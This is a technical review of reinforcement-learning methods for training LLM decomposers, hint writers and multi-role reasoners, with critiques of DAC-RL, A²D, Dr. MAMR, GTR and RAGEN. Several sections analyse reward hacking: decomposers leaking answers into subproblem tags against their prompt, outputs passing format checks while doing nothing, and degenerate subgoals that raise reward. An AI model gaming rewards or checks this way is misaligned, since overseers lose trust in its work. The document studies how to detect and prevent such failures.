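During GRPO training, the Qwen2.5 model at first kept tool calls and ordinary text separate. Pieces of tool-call markup then began to appear in its text, and by the end most of its outputs had collapsed. Certain control tokens had become so probable that they displaced the content.

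The model had not lost its underlying ability to use tools, and the damage was mostly limited to the call format used in training. Hao and colleagues tested it with unfamiliar tools on another benchmark, ACEBench. When calls had to be in the training format, the trained model scored 0 and the original model scored 31.6. When the benchmark used its own call format, the trained model scored 24.75 and the original 26.0.

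An all-or-nothing format rule would not have prevented this, because a call that failed the task already earned 0 whether or not it was well formed. At the Qwen2.5 model's initial test score of 3.5%, about three-quarters of groups of eight would contain only failures, and the policy would learn nothing from them. An additive format reward would at least distinguish well-formed failures from malformed ones, but Hao and colleagues did not include it among the remedies they compared.

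Their remedies add supervised training on correct examples. The table gives the average BFCL-V3 score at the end of training.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| GRPO alone | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| One of eight rollouts replaced by a correct one | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Supervised training on BFCL, then reinforcement learning | 17.25 | 0.0 |
| Interleaved, with correct solutions to failed tasks | 20.0 | 23.25 |
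| Interleaved, with written analyses added | 25.75 | 19.5 |

Interleaving means alternating between blocks of reinforcement learning and supervised training. In the simpler version, the supervised blocks use correct solutions to tasks on which every rollout had failed. The other version adds analyses that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini wrote about the model's rollouts. Both versions prevented the collapse, but putting a correct rollout into each GRPO group did not.

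Much of the gain may come from the supervised examples. Supervised training alone brought Qwen3-1.7B to 20.0, so interleaving added 3.25 points in one version and lowered the score by half a point in the other. For the Qwen2.5 model, the paper gives an average of 16.75 after supervised training alone, but the four scores beside it average 8, so it's hard to say how much reinforcement learning added.

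Qwen3-1.7B's score of 0 after supervised training and then reinforcement learning also seems to have come from a formatting problem. The model did well for a while before it collapsed. During reinforcement learning, the developers placed an empty reasoning block before each action to turn off the model's thinking mode, but the supervised examples had no such block. Hao and colleagues attribute the collapse to this mismatch.

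Interleaving also made the Qwen2.5 model more dependent on the format it had practised. On ACEBench's own call format, its score fell from 26.0 to 8.75 after interleaving with correct solutions and to 12.0 after interleaving with written analyses. Supervised training alone reduced it to 0.

### What the tags contain

A format check can confirm that a list has subproblem tags, but not that the tags contain subproblems rather than solution steps. The rule on the conquering stage has the same limit because it checks only for labels. The solution described earlier, which was complete before the second subproblem, could count towards the 92.1% if it included the remaining labels.

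He and colleagues wrote rules that check somewhat more. Their program compares the model's stated reasoning with the action that follows, and gives the whole rollout a reward of 0 if, for example, the model says it will look at one part of the video and then requests another. It also rejects redundant actions. These rules improved both accuracy and consistency, but they can't detect whether the requested frames were relevant. A model may state that it will request certain frames, request them, and answer correctly from what it had already seen, even if those frames were useless. He and colleagues therefore gave little or no bonus for requesting frames, and a larger one for converting a timestamp into a frame number, which has a definite right answer.

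## Rewarding intermediate outputs that help reach the answer

Counts and format checks can't tell whether a list of subproblems is useful, so developers also reward lists for helping the solver. Early versions used hand-built scores. Juneja, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *Small Language Models Fine-tuned to Coordinate Larger Language Models Improve Complex Reasoning*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model to write subproblems for a larger, frozen OpenAI model. Their reward added up five scores:

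- the share of the question's nouns and numbers that appear in the subproblems
- whether each answer is about the thing its subproblem asked for
- whether the solver's operations come in the same order as in a reference solution
- whether the subproblems brought the solver's reasoning closer to the reference
- whether the final answer is correct.

The second score can reach about 2 for each subproblem, while a correct final answer adds only 1. The score also doesn't measure whether the sub-answers are right. In one worked example, a good worker needs 12 hours to paint a house, and a subproblem asks how many good workers are needed to paint it in three hours. The solver answers three instead of four, but its answer still gets 0.70 for similarity to the question.

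*LM²* (Juneja, Dutta and Chakraborty, 2024) used a separate verifier model to check the sub-answers for mistakes. The reward was +1 for a sub-answer without mistakes, with penalties of 0.05 for a calculation error and 0.2 for a misunderstood question. Training on this reward raised average accuracy from 16.4% to 26.0% across the categories of JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian entrance exam. But the reward has no term for the final answer, and a decomposer could easily get +1 by asking for a number that the question already states.

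### Scoring by later success

Newer methods give the list to a solver, sample several solutions and check only their final answers. If c of m solutions are correct, c/m is an unbiased estimate of V(z), the success rate of rollouts that continue from the list. The estimate needs no reference solution and no model to grade the steps.

The estimate is noisy when m is small. With eight solutions and a true success rate of 50%, its standard error is about 18 percentage points, so a mediocre list will often score higher than a good one. Sampling more solutions takes more compute, although DAC-RL needs its eight solutions per list anyway to train the conquering stage.

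### The average-accuracy reward in DAC-RL

Liang and colleagues first used this estimate directly as the reward for a list, which led to the answer leakage described earlier. In their example, which asks for 53.463 + 12.9873 to the nearest thousandth, the model filled its five subproblem tags as follows:

1. It added the numbers and got 66.4503.
2. It rounded this to 66.450, because the fourth decimal is 3.
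3. It repeated that the result is 66.450.
4. It wrote that it had confirmed the result, and gave 66.450 as the final answer.
5. It gave 66.450 again, in a box.

The division prompt forbids this, and Liang and colleagues conclude that the policy tends to follow the reward when it conflicts with the prompt.

It isn't obvious why leakage should raise the reward, since the same model writes both the list and the solutions. Suppose the model gets a problem right half the time, whether it is writing the list or a solution. If the solver copies any answer it finds in the list, a leaked answer makes all eight solutions right half the time and all eight wrong the other half. The average reward is 0.5, the same as when the list contains no answer.

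Leaking an answer raises the average reward once the solver can correct some of the wrong answers, because the model gets two chances at the problem, one in each stage. If half of the leaked answers are correct and the solver corrects 20% of the wrong ones, the average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Leaking also lets the model solve the problem directly, which most models are initially better at than dividing it up.

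### Requiring only one correct solution

Their fix was the helpfulness constraint described earlier, which requires only one correct solution out of eight. If each solution succeeds independently with probability v, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − v)^8. Raising v from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.5 to the average accuracy but only 0.004 to this chance, so leaking the answer does very little to help meet the constraint.

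Leaking an answer can even lower the chance of passing. In the example above, a list that leaks nothing passes with probability 0.996. A leaked answer is right half the time, and when it is wrong, at least one of the eight solutions is still correct with probability 1 − 0.8^8, or 0.83. The leaking list therefore passes with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.83, or about 0.92. Its probability is lower because a wrong leak tends to spoil all eight solutions at once, while independent attempts rarely all fail.

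Leakage could still be rewarded on hard problems. If the solver's success rate is 0.05, the chance of at least one correct solution is 0.34, and a correct leaked answer would raise it to nearly 1. If the division stage finds the answer with probability 0.05 and the solver ignores wrong leaks, leaking raises the chance to about 0.37 (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.34). If the solver copies wrong leaks, the chance falls to 0.05. The repair therefore works best when solvers copy any answer they find in the list, or when the division stage is unlikely to solve the problem.

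Liang and colleagues report that the new reward prevented the early solving, but they don't give the share of lists that leaked under either reward. The average-accuracy reward also appears to have replaced the whole division reward, including the format and quantity constraints, so several things changed at once. The change in the helpfulness score is the likelier cause of the improvement, because the rounding example would have passed both constraints.

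### The cost of saturation

Once the solver is reasonably good, even an unhelpful list usually passes, so the at-least-one reward saturates. The last column below gives the share of groups of four equally good lists in which some pass and others fail. In the remaining groups, helpfulness has no effect on the advantages.

| Success rate of each solution | Chance that a list passes | Groups with mixed results |
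|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 27% |
| 5% | 0.34 | 79% |
| 20% | 0.83 | 52% |
| 50% | 0.996 | 2% |

If the solver gets a problem right half the time, a list that raised its success rate to 90% would be a large improvement, but the policy would almost never learn to prefer that list. Many of a model's pass@1 failures may be on problems it solves only some of the time. Saturation is worse with more attempts per problem, which is why Decugis and colleagues used logmeanexp.

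Another remedy is to change the solver. Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Refiner to Unlock Them All*, trained Qwen3-4B to rewrite a question before a frozen solver answers it. They used three solvers, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. If every rewrite of a question led to a correct answer, they moved the question to a weaker solver, and if none did, they moved it to a stronger one. On an easy question, a weaker solver may fail with a poor rewrite and succeed with a good one, so the two rewrites again receive different rewards.

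Removing this mechanism lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 points across three solvers and two benchmarks. The smallest solver's score on GSM-Plus, a set of altered school mathematics problems, fell from 61.6% to 54.9%. Training against weak solvers may still produce rewrites that a strong solver doesn't need. Some stronger solvers gained less from the rewrites, with an average gain of 1.7 points for Qwen3-8B compared with 7.2 for the 0.6B model.

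### Penalising leaks directly

Leakage increases the reward much more when the model writing the intermediate output is better than the solver. A 4B model can solve many problems that a 0.6B model can't, so the easiest way for Zhou and colleagues' model to earn its reward is often to put the answer in the question.

The reward includes a penalty when rewriting the question makes the correct answer much easier to predict. A judge model computes the answer's perplexity after the original question and after the rewrite. For a one-token answer, perplexity is 1 divided by the probability the judge assigns to it. If that probability is 10% after the original question and 80% after the rewrite, perplexity falls from 10 to 1.25, a ratio of 8. The penalty applies if the ratio is above a set threshold.

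Without the penalty, validation accuracy rose quickly at first and then declined, but it ended only 0.6 to 2.2 points lower than with the penalty. Removing the choice of solvers lowered accuracy more in all six comparisons, so saturation seems to have been a bigger problem than leakage in this experiment. Zhou and colleagues measured only a modest loss from leakage, although they warn that it can cause "catastrophic failure" with new solvers.

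The penalty also has to distinguish leakage from help, and the two overlap. One question in the paper asks for the sum of all multiples of 3 between 100 and 200. The trained model rewrites it as the sum of an arithmetic series that starts at 102, ends at 198 and has a common difference of 3. Zhou and colleagues present this as removing ambiguity, but finding the first and last terms is also part of the solution. Any useful hint should make the right answer somewhat more predictable, so a strict threshold would penalise good hints as well as leaks.

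Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, faced a harder case. Their hint-writing model sees the reference solution, so it could copy out the answer every time. It writes hints for questions that the solver has just failed on every attempt, and the solver then tries again with each hint. If a share p of G new attempts succeed, the first part of the hint's reward is

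s = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

This reward is the chance that a fresh group of G attempts, each succeeding with probability p, contains both right and wrong answers. It is zero when every new attempt succeeds, so a hint that gives the answer away completely gets no reward. But the formula doesn't distinguish well between partial leaks and good hints. With eight attempts, a hint after which seven succeed gets a reward of 0.66, the same as a hint after which one succeeds.

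The second part of the reward measures what Xia and colleagues call hint reliance. For a correct solution τ to question q with hint h, it is

ρ = log π(τ | q + h) − log π(τ | q)

A solution that would have been likely without the hint has reliance near zero. A hint to try factoring an expression should produce low reliance, because the solver could have thought of it, while a hint that writes out the factors would produce high reliance. The reward multiplies s by a factor that shrinks as the correct solutions' average reliance grows. Hints that state the answer or a key intermediate result also get a fixed penalty.

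Xia and colleagues prove that the success rate without the hint is at least p_h · exp(−ρ_c), where p_h is the success rate with the hint and ρ_c is the average reliance of correct solutions. For p_h = 0.5 and ρ_c = 2, this lower bound is 6.8%. In practice they divide reliance by the number of tokens, and the guarantee doesn't cover this per-token measure. If correct solutions are 500 tokens long and each has a total reliance of 10, their reliance per token is only 0.02, but for p_h = 0.5 the bound guarantees a success rate of just 0.002%.

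Low reliance is a sensible goal here because the solver has to work without hints after training. It would be the wrong goal for a system like DAC-RL, which also uses its lists at test time. A list that gives the solver an approach it would never have tried produces high reliance, and getting such lists is the main reason to divide problems.

### Training a decomposer in A²D

Chen and colleagues' method, A²D, uses an at-least-one reward without a leak penalty. It starts with two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One becomes the decomposer, and the other, the "proxy reasoner", is used only to test the decomposer's output.

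The decomposer's prompt asks for several sub-questions, without reasoning steps or solutions. The proxy reasoner then receives the original question, with the sub-questions as tips that it can refer to, and makes several attempts. The quality reward R_Q is 1 if at least one attempt is correct, and 0 otherwise. The format reward R_F is 1 if the response starts with a sub-question tag, no sub-question contains a second tag, and the whole response is longer than ten characters. GRPO trains the decomposer on the product

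R = R_Q × R_F

There is no minimum number of sub-questions. After training, the decomposer writes about two per question, in 50 to 60 tokens altogether.

Chen and colleagues tested variants of this reward by giving each decomposer's sub-questions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measuring pass@k on four mathematics benchmarks:

| Decomposer's reward | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Minerva | Average |
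|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 20.8 | 18.3 | 82.9 | 30.7 | 38.2 |
| At least one correct, no format reward | 15.8 | 16.7 | 83.2 | 30.4 | 36.5 |
| Pass@1, no format reward | 16.3 | 14.9 | 81.5 | 28.5 | 35.3 |
| No training | 17.1 | 13.0 | 78.6 | 28.1 | 34.2 |

Training with the full reward added 4 points on average, with gains on all four benchmarks. The evidence for each part of the reward is weaker. About three-quarters of the format reward's 1.7-point contribution comes from AIME 2024, where a 5-point difference is only one and a half problems out of 30. Replacing the at-least-one reward with a pass@1 reward lowered the average by another 1.2 points, although it slightly raised the AIME 2024 score.

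An example printed in the paper shows a second case of answer leakage, independent of Liang and colleagues' case. In a class of 50 students, 28 take part in a mathematics competition, 21 are in the science club and 6 do neither, and the question is how many do both. The decomposer trained on pass@1 without a format reward wrote a complete solution inside a sub-question tag, ending with the correct answer, 5. The decomposer trained on the full reward wrote two general questions about set theory and equations.

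This comparison changes two things at once, so it doesn't show which part of the full reward prevented the leak. The leaked solution starts with the right tag, uses it once and is much longer than ten characters, so it would apparently have passed the format reward's checks. That suggests the at-least-one reward prevented the leak, as in DAC-RL. Training a decomposer on pass@1 with the format reward would settle the question, but Chen and colleagues don't report doing so.

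They also searched the trained decomposer's sub-questions for phrases such as "Answer:" and "Answer is" and found none. This is a weak test, because the leaked solution to the set problem contains neither phrase. The short length of the sub-questions is better evidence that the decomposer wasn't writing out solutions, although a final answer can fit in a few tokens.

The trained decomposer's sub-questions serve as hints for a second model, the reasoner. The reasoner trains with ordinary reinforcement learning, and when its average reward on a problem is low, it also tries the problem with the sub-questions in the prompt. It then learns to reproduce some of the correct solutions from the original question alone, so that it won't need the sub-questions later.

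This raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average accuracy on eight benchmarks to 26.5%, compared with 23.4% for GRPO and 20.9% before training. Sub-questions from the same decomposer also helped two Llama models, but only by 0.7 and 1.2 points over GRPO.

### Guidance or a different prompt

Some of A²D's sub-questions are general enough to fit many other problems. For the set problem, the first is how to use the given information "to apply principles of set theory", and the second is how to set up equations or relationships between the sets. These sub-questions may point the solver to a useful method, but they may also help simply because the changed prompt makes the solver sample some solutions more often.

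The at-least-one reward can itself favour vague sub-questions. Suppose the solver succeeds 20% of the time with a vague list. A specific list recommends one approach, which is right half the time. The solver then succeeds 60% of the time if the approach is right and never if it is wrong. With eight attempts, the two lists compare as follows:

| List | Average accuracy | Chance of at least one success |
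|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Specific | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The specific list is better on average, but the at-least-one reward is much higher for the vague one because it leaves the solver free to try different approaches. On a harder problem, the specific list can earn the higher reward. If the solver succeeds only 2% of the time with the vague list, and 30% of the time with the specific one when its approach is right, the chance of at least one success is 0.15 with the vague list and 0.47 with the specific one. Chen and colleagues similarly conclude that abstract hints help pass@k and detailed ones help pass@1, though they support this mainly with the printed example.

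The gain from training the decomposer is some evidence that the content of the sub-questions matters, because the untrained decomposer also adds sub-questions to the prompt. But the untrained decomposer may write misleading sub-questions, and training could have raised the score just by making them harmless. A direct test would give the solver sub-questions written for a different problem of the same type and similar length. If these worked equally well, the original sub-questions would not be guiding the solver through its particular problem. A second control, using a fixed set of general tips, would show whether the decomposer does anything that a good prompt couldn't.

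The second stage needs its own control. Chen and colleagues report that a version "without sub-question guidance" averaged 30.4% on four benchmarks, compared with 35.4% for the full method. The reduced version's four scores are identical to those of ordinary GRPO, so it seems to have dropped the extra supervised training along with the sub-questions. Part of the 5-point difference could come from that training. The right control would keep the supervised training on correct solutions, but sample them using a prompt with either no sub-questions or unrelated ones.

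### Outputs that only the training solver can use

A reward based on a solver's success can also lead to intermediate outputs useful only to that solver. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) reports this for a system that writes programs from examples of their inputs and outputs. A decomposer proposes subgoals, and another model, the synthesizer, writes part of the program for each one.

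When the decomposer trained only on the synthesizer's success and a term that encouraged variety, it drifted to degenerate subgoals. Its reward still improved, and accuracy in writing the pieces of program rose to 58–60% on one set of training tasks and 53–54% on another, because the synthesizer could still recover parts of the correct programs from these subgoals. But the subgoals didn't help on new tasks, and the reward curve alone would not have shown this.

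Adding a supervised loss that trained the decomposer on correct subgoals at the same time prevented the drift and raised the two training accuracies to 70–73% and 65–67%. According to the paper, this is because the synthesizer's success is informative only for subgoals similar to those it trained on. Supervision alone wasn't enough either, because the synthesizer didn't always act on correct subgoals. The supervised loss kept the decomposer to familiar subgoals, and the reward selected the ones that worked best.

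A language model that can follow many kinds of instructions may be less fragile than this synthesizer, and A²D's sub-questions did transfer to other models. Still, testing a decomposer with a solver it never trained with is an easy way to check whether its sub-questions transfer.

### Comparing success with and without the output

Neither DAC-RL nor A²D accounts in its rewards for whether the solver would have succeeded without the list. Doing so requires measuring the list's gain, which is the solver's success rate with the list minus its success rate without it, or V_decompose − V_direct in the earlier notation. Gain differs from causal influence, because a list can greatly change what the solver writes without improving its accuracy.

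Two existing methods use parts of this idea. Juneja and colleagues' 2023 reward compared the solver's reasoning with and without the subproblems, but it scored the reasoning's similarity to a reference instead of whether the solver succeeded. Xia and colleagues write hints only for questions on which every attempt without a hint has just failed, so the success rate with a hint is already close to the improvement from the hint.

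Subtracting the direct success rate from each list's score would have no effect under GRPO, because all four lists for a problem would lose the same amount and subtracting the group's mean would cancel it. To affect training, the comparison with the direct success rate has to be used differently, for example to determine whether a list passes or whether to include a problem in the division training.

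Using this comparison to pass or fail individual lists would be very unreliable with small samples. If direct attempts succeed half the time and a list makes no difference, eight solutions written with the list will contain more correct answers than eight direct attempts about 40% of the time. Choosing problems by their average gain over several lists would be less noisy, and it would keep the policy from learning to divide problems that it solves better directly.

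The comparison would be most reliable as a check on the whole training run. DAC-RL samples 32 solutions for each of 256 problems in a batch, so eight direct attempts per problem would add 25% more solutions. Even if every success rate were near 50%, where the noise is greatest, the standard error of the average gain would be a little over one percentage point. If the gain fell to zero during training, that would show that the lists had stopped helping, even if every list still passed its format, quantity and helpfulness constraints.

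The direct attempts would need as many tokens as the list and its solution combined. Otherwise, a policy that leaks answers would seem to gain from its lists when the gain came from the extra tokens. The policy could also get worse at solving problems without a list because it no longer practises this, which would raise the measured gain even if the lists had not improved. Measuring the starting model's direct success rate on the same problems would help detect such a decline.

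## Intermediate outputs that are still written but no longer matter

An intermediate output can pass its count and format checks and still have no effect on the final answer. In some trained models, later steps do not use it. In others, it repeats the same phrase for every problem, so it contains nothing they could use.

### The idle reasoning role

Zhang and colleagues found the first kind of failure in ReMA, the system in which a planning role and a reasoning role take turns. The planning role is supposed to set goals and check progress, while the reasoning role does the calculations.

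One problem is to count the ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. After ReMA training, the planning role does the whole calculation in its first message. It accounts for the repeated L but not the repeated E, and gets 7!/2! = 2,520 instead of the correct 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260. The reasoning role sends a blank reply, the planning role declares the problem finished, and the reasoning role copies out 2,520. A reasoning role that counted the letters itself might have caught the mistake.

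A minimum length would rule out a blank reply but not a copied one, so Zhang and colleagues measured causal influence. They blocked the model's attention to a message's tokens and compared its predictions for the next message with and without the block. The score is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Suppose the model gives the next token a 90% chance of being "yes" and 10% of being "no" with the message visible, and 50% each with it hidden. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Hiding a blank message should change almost nothing, and a copied message should also score low because the model can still attend to the original.

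Before ReMA training, the planning and reasoning roles both had substantial influence, and the system solved 75.0% of MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. After training, the reasoning role had much less influence than the planning role, and the score was 74.4%. Zhang and colleagues then trained with prompts that told the planning role to leave the final answer to the reasoning role, and told the reasoning role never to give trivial replies. This narrowed the gap in influence and raised the score to 75.6%.

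These differences in accuracy are only three and six problems, and could easily be due to chance. The drop in influence is better evidence that something went wrong.

In a longer run with a 7B model, the reasoning role's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planning role's grew. After 150 steps, the average reward fell to zero. A 3B model trained on easier problems collapsed after only 20 steps. Zhang and colleagues attribute these crashes to the idle role, but that can't fully explain them. If the planning role is solving the problems alone, the system should still solve roughly as many as a single model. A reward of zero suggests that something else also broke, such as the format of the answers.

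### A process reward that failed

Having another model grade every turn can fail to fix this problem. When Zhang and colleagues tried it with a 7B model trained to judge mathematical steps, the run collapsed within about 30 training steps, which they attribute to reward hacking.

Another possible cause is their formula, which adds the grade to the importance ratio. This ratio is a message's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. To keep updates small, GRPO stops reinforcing a good rollout once the ratio passes a cap, often around 1.2. If the ratio is 1 and the grade is 0.8, the sum is 1.8, which is past the cap. Training would then stop reinforcing good rollouts but continue to penalize bad ones. If the code matches the formula, this experiment is weak evidence against process rewards.

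### Rewarding influence

Zhang and colleagues' own repair, Dr. MAMR, makes three changes. It removes the division by the number of turns, which can favour short conversations, and adds two terms to each message's advantage:

A_step = A + 0.1·C + 0.1·R

Here A is the usual advantage from the final answer, C rewards influence, and R rewards useful restarts. Dr. MAMR rescales all three before adding them.

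To calculate C, Dr. MAMR compares how probable the next message is with and without the current one. A single comparison is noisy and may depend on the exact wording, but sampling more continuations would take too much compute. Dr. MAMR therefore averages the comparison over messages with nearly the same meaning, including those from other rollouts. It counts two messages as similar if their vectors from a small language model have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. If three rollouts contain versions of "count the letters first" with influences of 30, 12 and 6, each receives their average, 16. Zhang and colleagues compare this averaging to Shapley values, which credit each member of a team with its average contribution across possible teams.

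Averaging can also hide differences between contexts. The message "Check that result" may be decisive after a mistake and redundant after a correct calculation, but it would get the same score in both cases.

The printed formula also appears to have the wrong sign. It defines influence as

Δℓ = log p_mask − log p_full

where p_full is the probability of the next message when the model can see the current one, and p_mask is its probability when the current one is hidden. Suppose a useful message raises the log probability of the next one from −50 to −20. Its score is −50 − (−20) = −30, while a blank message scores about 0. Rescaling doesn't change their order, and the reward adds the result with a positive weight. Taken literally, the formula would reward blank messages over useful ones.

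The influence of both roles rose during Dr. MAMR training, so the code may well use the opposite sign. The same order of subtraction is correct in the restart reward, and the error may have come from reusing that expression. Anyone reimplementing the method should reverse the subtraction and check that a blank message scores lower than a useful one.

Even when the influence measure has the right sign, it doesn't show whether a message is correct. The planning message that got 2,520 strongly influenced the final reply, which copied its mistake. A check that confirms an earlier result may have little influence, although it would have been valuable if the result had been wrong. The measure also covers only the next message, so a fact that the model uses three turns later may get no credit.

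The measure could also be misleading when applied to Liang and colleagues' lists of subproblems. If a solution repeats the list's headings, hiding the list would make that solution much less probable. The list would therefore seem influential even if the model solved the whole problem under the first heading and only appeared to work through the others.

### Rewarding restarts

Longer conversations between the roles give early mistakes more chances to cause errors in later turns. Dr. MAMR lets the reasoning role write a restart marker to discard its earlier replies and begin again from the planning role's instructions. The untrained model rarely wrote this marker, so Zhang and colleagues first trained it on example conversations into which GPT-4o had inserted faulty reasoning followed by a restart.

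To score a restart, the method hides the reasoning role's earlier replies and recalculates the probability of its final message:

| Final answer | Final message becomes more likely | Final message becomes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −1 | +1 |

A restart therefore earns a reward if the discarded replies were making a correct answer less likely or a wrong one more likely. Only the direction of the change counts, so a tiny change earns as much as a large one. If the final message copies an answer from the planning role, hiding the old replies will hardly affect it, and the reward may be close to random.

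The paper's example of a successful restart has this problem. The task is to find the area of a quadrilateral whose corners are the points where two parabolas meet a circle. The reasoning role finds all four points correctly, restarts, and lists the same four points again. The planning role then calculates the area, and the reasoning role copies it. Zhang and colleagues describe the restart as recovery from an earlier mistake, but the first attempt contained none.

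An earlier test is better evidence that restarts can help. Without extra training, a prompt that allowed restarts raised pass@1 by about 8% on OlympiadBench and on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems.

### Results for Dr. MAMR

The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over seven mathematics benchmarks. All the models are from the Qwen2.5-Instruct family.

| Size | One role, GRPO | Two roles, no training | Two roles, ReMA | Two roles, Dr. MAMR |
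|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 45.70 | 30.63 | 42.62 | 48.07 |
| 7B | 55.08 | 50.24 | 51.97 | 58.43 |
| 14B | 58.05 | 55.41 | 57.24 | 62.49 |

ReMA did worse than training a single role at every size, and Dr. MAMR did better. With the 7B model, Dr. MAMR beat the single role by 3.4 points and scored higher on all seven benchmarks. Some of this advantage may come from the examples written with GPT-4o, which the single-role model apparently didn't receive.

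Zhang and colleagues also removed each part of the method in turn, and tested the resulting 7B models on four of the benchmarks:

| Version | AIME 2024 | AMC23 | Gaokao 2023 | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 20.0 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 52.3 | 50.0 |
| Division by turns restored | 13.3 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 47.9 | 45.0 |
| No influence reward | 13.3 | 52.5 | 63.4 | 45.3 | 43.6 |
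| No restarts | 16.7 | 57.5 | 63.9 | 50.6 | 47.2 |

Single-role GRPO averages 46.2 on the same four sets, so the system lost its advantage over a single role without either the influence reward or the change to the division. The AIME and AMC sets are small, but OlympiadBench is much larger and gives the same ranking. The comparison measures only accuracy, so it doesn't show which change kept the reasoning role active. The rise in measured influence is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the method directly rewards a closely related quantity.

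### The same thought in different states

An intermediate output can also lose its connection to the problem. In *GTR*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-7B, an open model that reads images, to play a card game. The model has to build a formula that equals 24 from four cards, using each card once. At every step it writes down the cards, the current formula and a plan, then adds one number or symbol to the formula. The reward is 10 for a correct formula and −1 for an illegal move or a wrong formula.

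During ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent began to write the same thought in different states. For example, it wrote that it should append 10, then appended 10 whether or not the move was legal. Wei and colleagues call this "thought collapse".

In one printed game, the thoughts vary but are just as useless. The agent lists seven different sets of cards in ten steps, although the cards never change. Every thought has the required fields, and some of the planned formulas equal 24. But the agent keeps trying to add numbers it can't use, and the game rejects seven moves in a row. As with reworded boilerplate, a measure of variety could miss this failure.

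A 13B model showed the same pattern, and doubling training to 30,000 steps didn't help. Thought collapse did not appear in three simpler card games that take fewer moves. A formula in the 24-points game can take more than ten moves, so an agent that rarely completes one gets little information about which thoughts were good.

Having a model grade the thoughts increased the total reward somewhat, but not the share of games won. Wei and colleagues argue that a single number gives the agent too little guidance. They therefore used GPT-4o as a corrector, which works in three steps:

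1. It reads the cards and runs a program that finds every formula equal to 24.
2. It checks whether the agent identified the cards, proposed a possible formula and chose the right next move.
3. If anything is wrong, it writes a corrected thought.

The agent learns to reproduce the corrected thoughts through supervised training, while PPO trains it on the game's rewards. The system keeps all earlier corrections because training only on recent ones limited later progress.

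| Player | Games won |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B before reinforcement learning | 3.0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.5% |
| Training on corrected thoughts only | 11.0% |
| GPT-4o with the formula program | 13.5% |
| GTR, with both kinds of training | 17.5% |

Imitating the corrected thoughts accounts for 8 of the 14.5 points that GTR gained over the starting model, and reinforcement learning adds the other 6.5. GTR also beat its own corrector, so it did more than imitate. But the corrections give the agent solutions that ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't provide. When Wei and colleagues removed the formula program, the agent's performance did not improve. Much of the gain may come from showing the agent what to do, so the full gain can't be credited to preventing collapse.

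The corrections also had to continue. When their weight was gradually reduced to let the agent explore more freely, the agent made less progress, and its thoughts seemed to deteriorate again. In this game, the outcome reward didn't maintain the good thoughts the agent had begun to learn.

GTR makes thoughts more accurate, but it doesn't test whether the agent uses them. The agent could learn to write correct thoughts while choosing correct moves from the picture alone. Hiding the thought and checking whether the move changes would help show whether the move depends on it.

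### One phrase for every situation

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, saw a similar pattern in text-only agents. One task is to choose between two slot-machine arms called Dragon and Phoenix. One always pays 0.15, and the other pays 1 a quarter of the time, which is better on average. Before training, the model speculated about what the names might imply. By step 150, its answers had settled into variations on "My initial intention is to pick arm Dragon", with no reason given. Wang and colleagues call this an "Echo Trap".

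The reasoning also became shorter, falling from 66 tokens to 18 over 200 steps in the slot-machine task and from 307 to 90 in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Length alone is a poor measure of collapse, because shorter reasoning isn't necessarily worse, especially when the choice is the same every time and the model has already learned which arm is better.

An example from Sokoban shows how the reward can reinforce irrelevant reasoning. In the first turn, the agent writes that it has reached the target and needs to push it, although targets can't move. Its first two moves run into a wall, and the third happens to push the box into the right row. Two turns later, the box is on the target and the agent earns a positive reward, which also reinforces the mistaken thought.

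In several runs, differences in reward between attempts at the same problem shrank well before performance fell, so Wang and colleagues trained only on the problems where rewards varied most. With PPO on FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice, keeping the top 75% of problems delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping the top half prevented it.

### Testing whether reasoning fits its problem

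In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues tried to measure relevance directly. They take the model's reasoning for one problem and calculate its probability under the model after each problem in the batch. Retrieval accuracy is the share of cases in which the original problem makes the reasoning most probable. With eight problems, reasoning that fits all of them equally well would have a retrieval accuracy of only 12.5%, which is chance. The test needs no second model or reference solutions.

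A continuous version of the measure takes the log probability of the reasoning given the problem it was written for and subtracts the log of its average probability across all the problems. With eight problems, the result is 0 if the reasoning is equally likely after each, and ln 8, or about 2.08, if it is likely only after its own.

Format checks could not replace the relevance measure, because some runs had almost perfectly formatted outputs whose reasoning depended little on the problem. Across runs, the best version of the relevance measure had a rank correlation of 0.39 with task success, while the entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. Relevance is therefore the better warning sign, though its correlation with success is modest.

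Wang and colleagues argue that models drift towards templates because the reward has little effect on an update when all attempts at a problem earn similar rewards. The update then comes mostly from the penalty for moving away from the starting model and the bonus for high entropy, neither of which favours reasoning that fits the problem. In one test on Sokoban, they ranked problems by how much rewards varied and trained a separate model on each quarter. Training on the quarter with the most variation gave a success rate of 21.1% and a relevance score of 0.95, compared with 11.0% and 0.73 for the quarter with the least.

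This supports choosing problems with varied rewards, but the explanation for the templates is less convincing. A penalty for drifting from the starting model should help preserve relevant reasoning if the starting model had it. The paper's own appendix argues that staying close to the starting model preserves relevance, and it reports that relevance scores stayed steady in runs with either regularization method.

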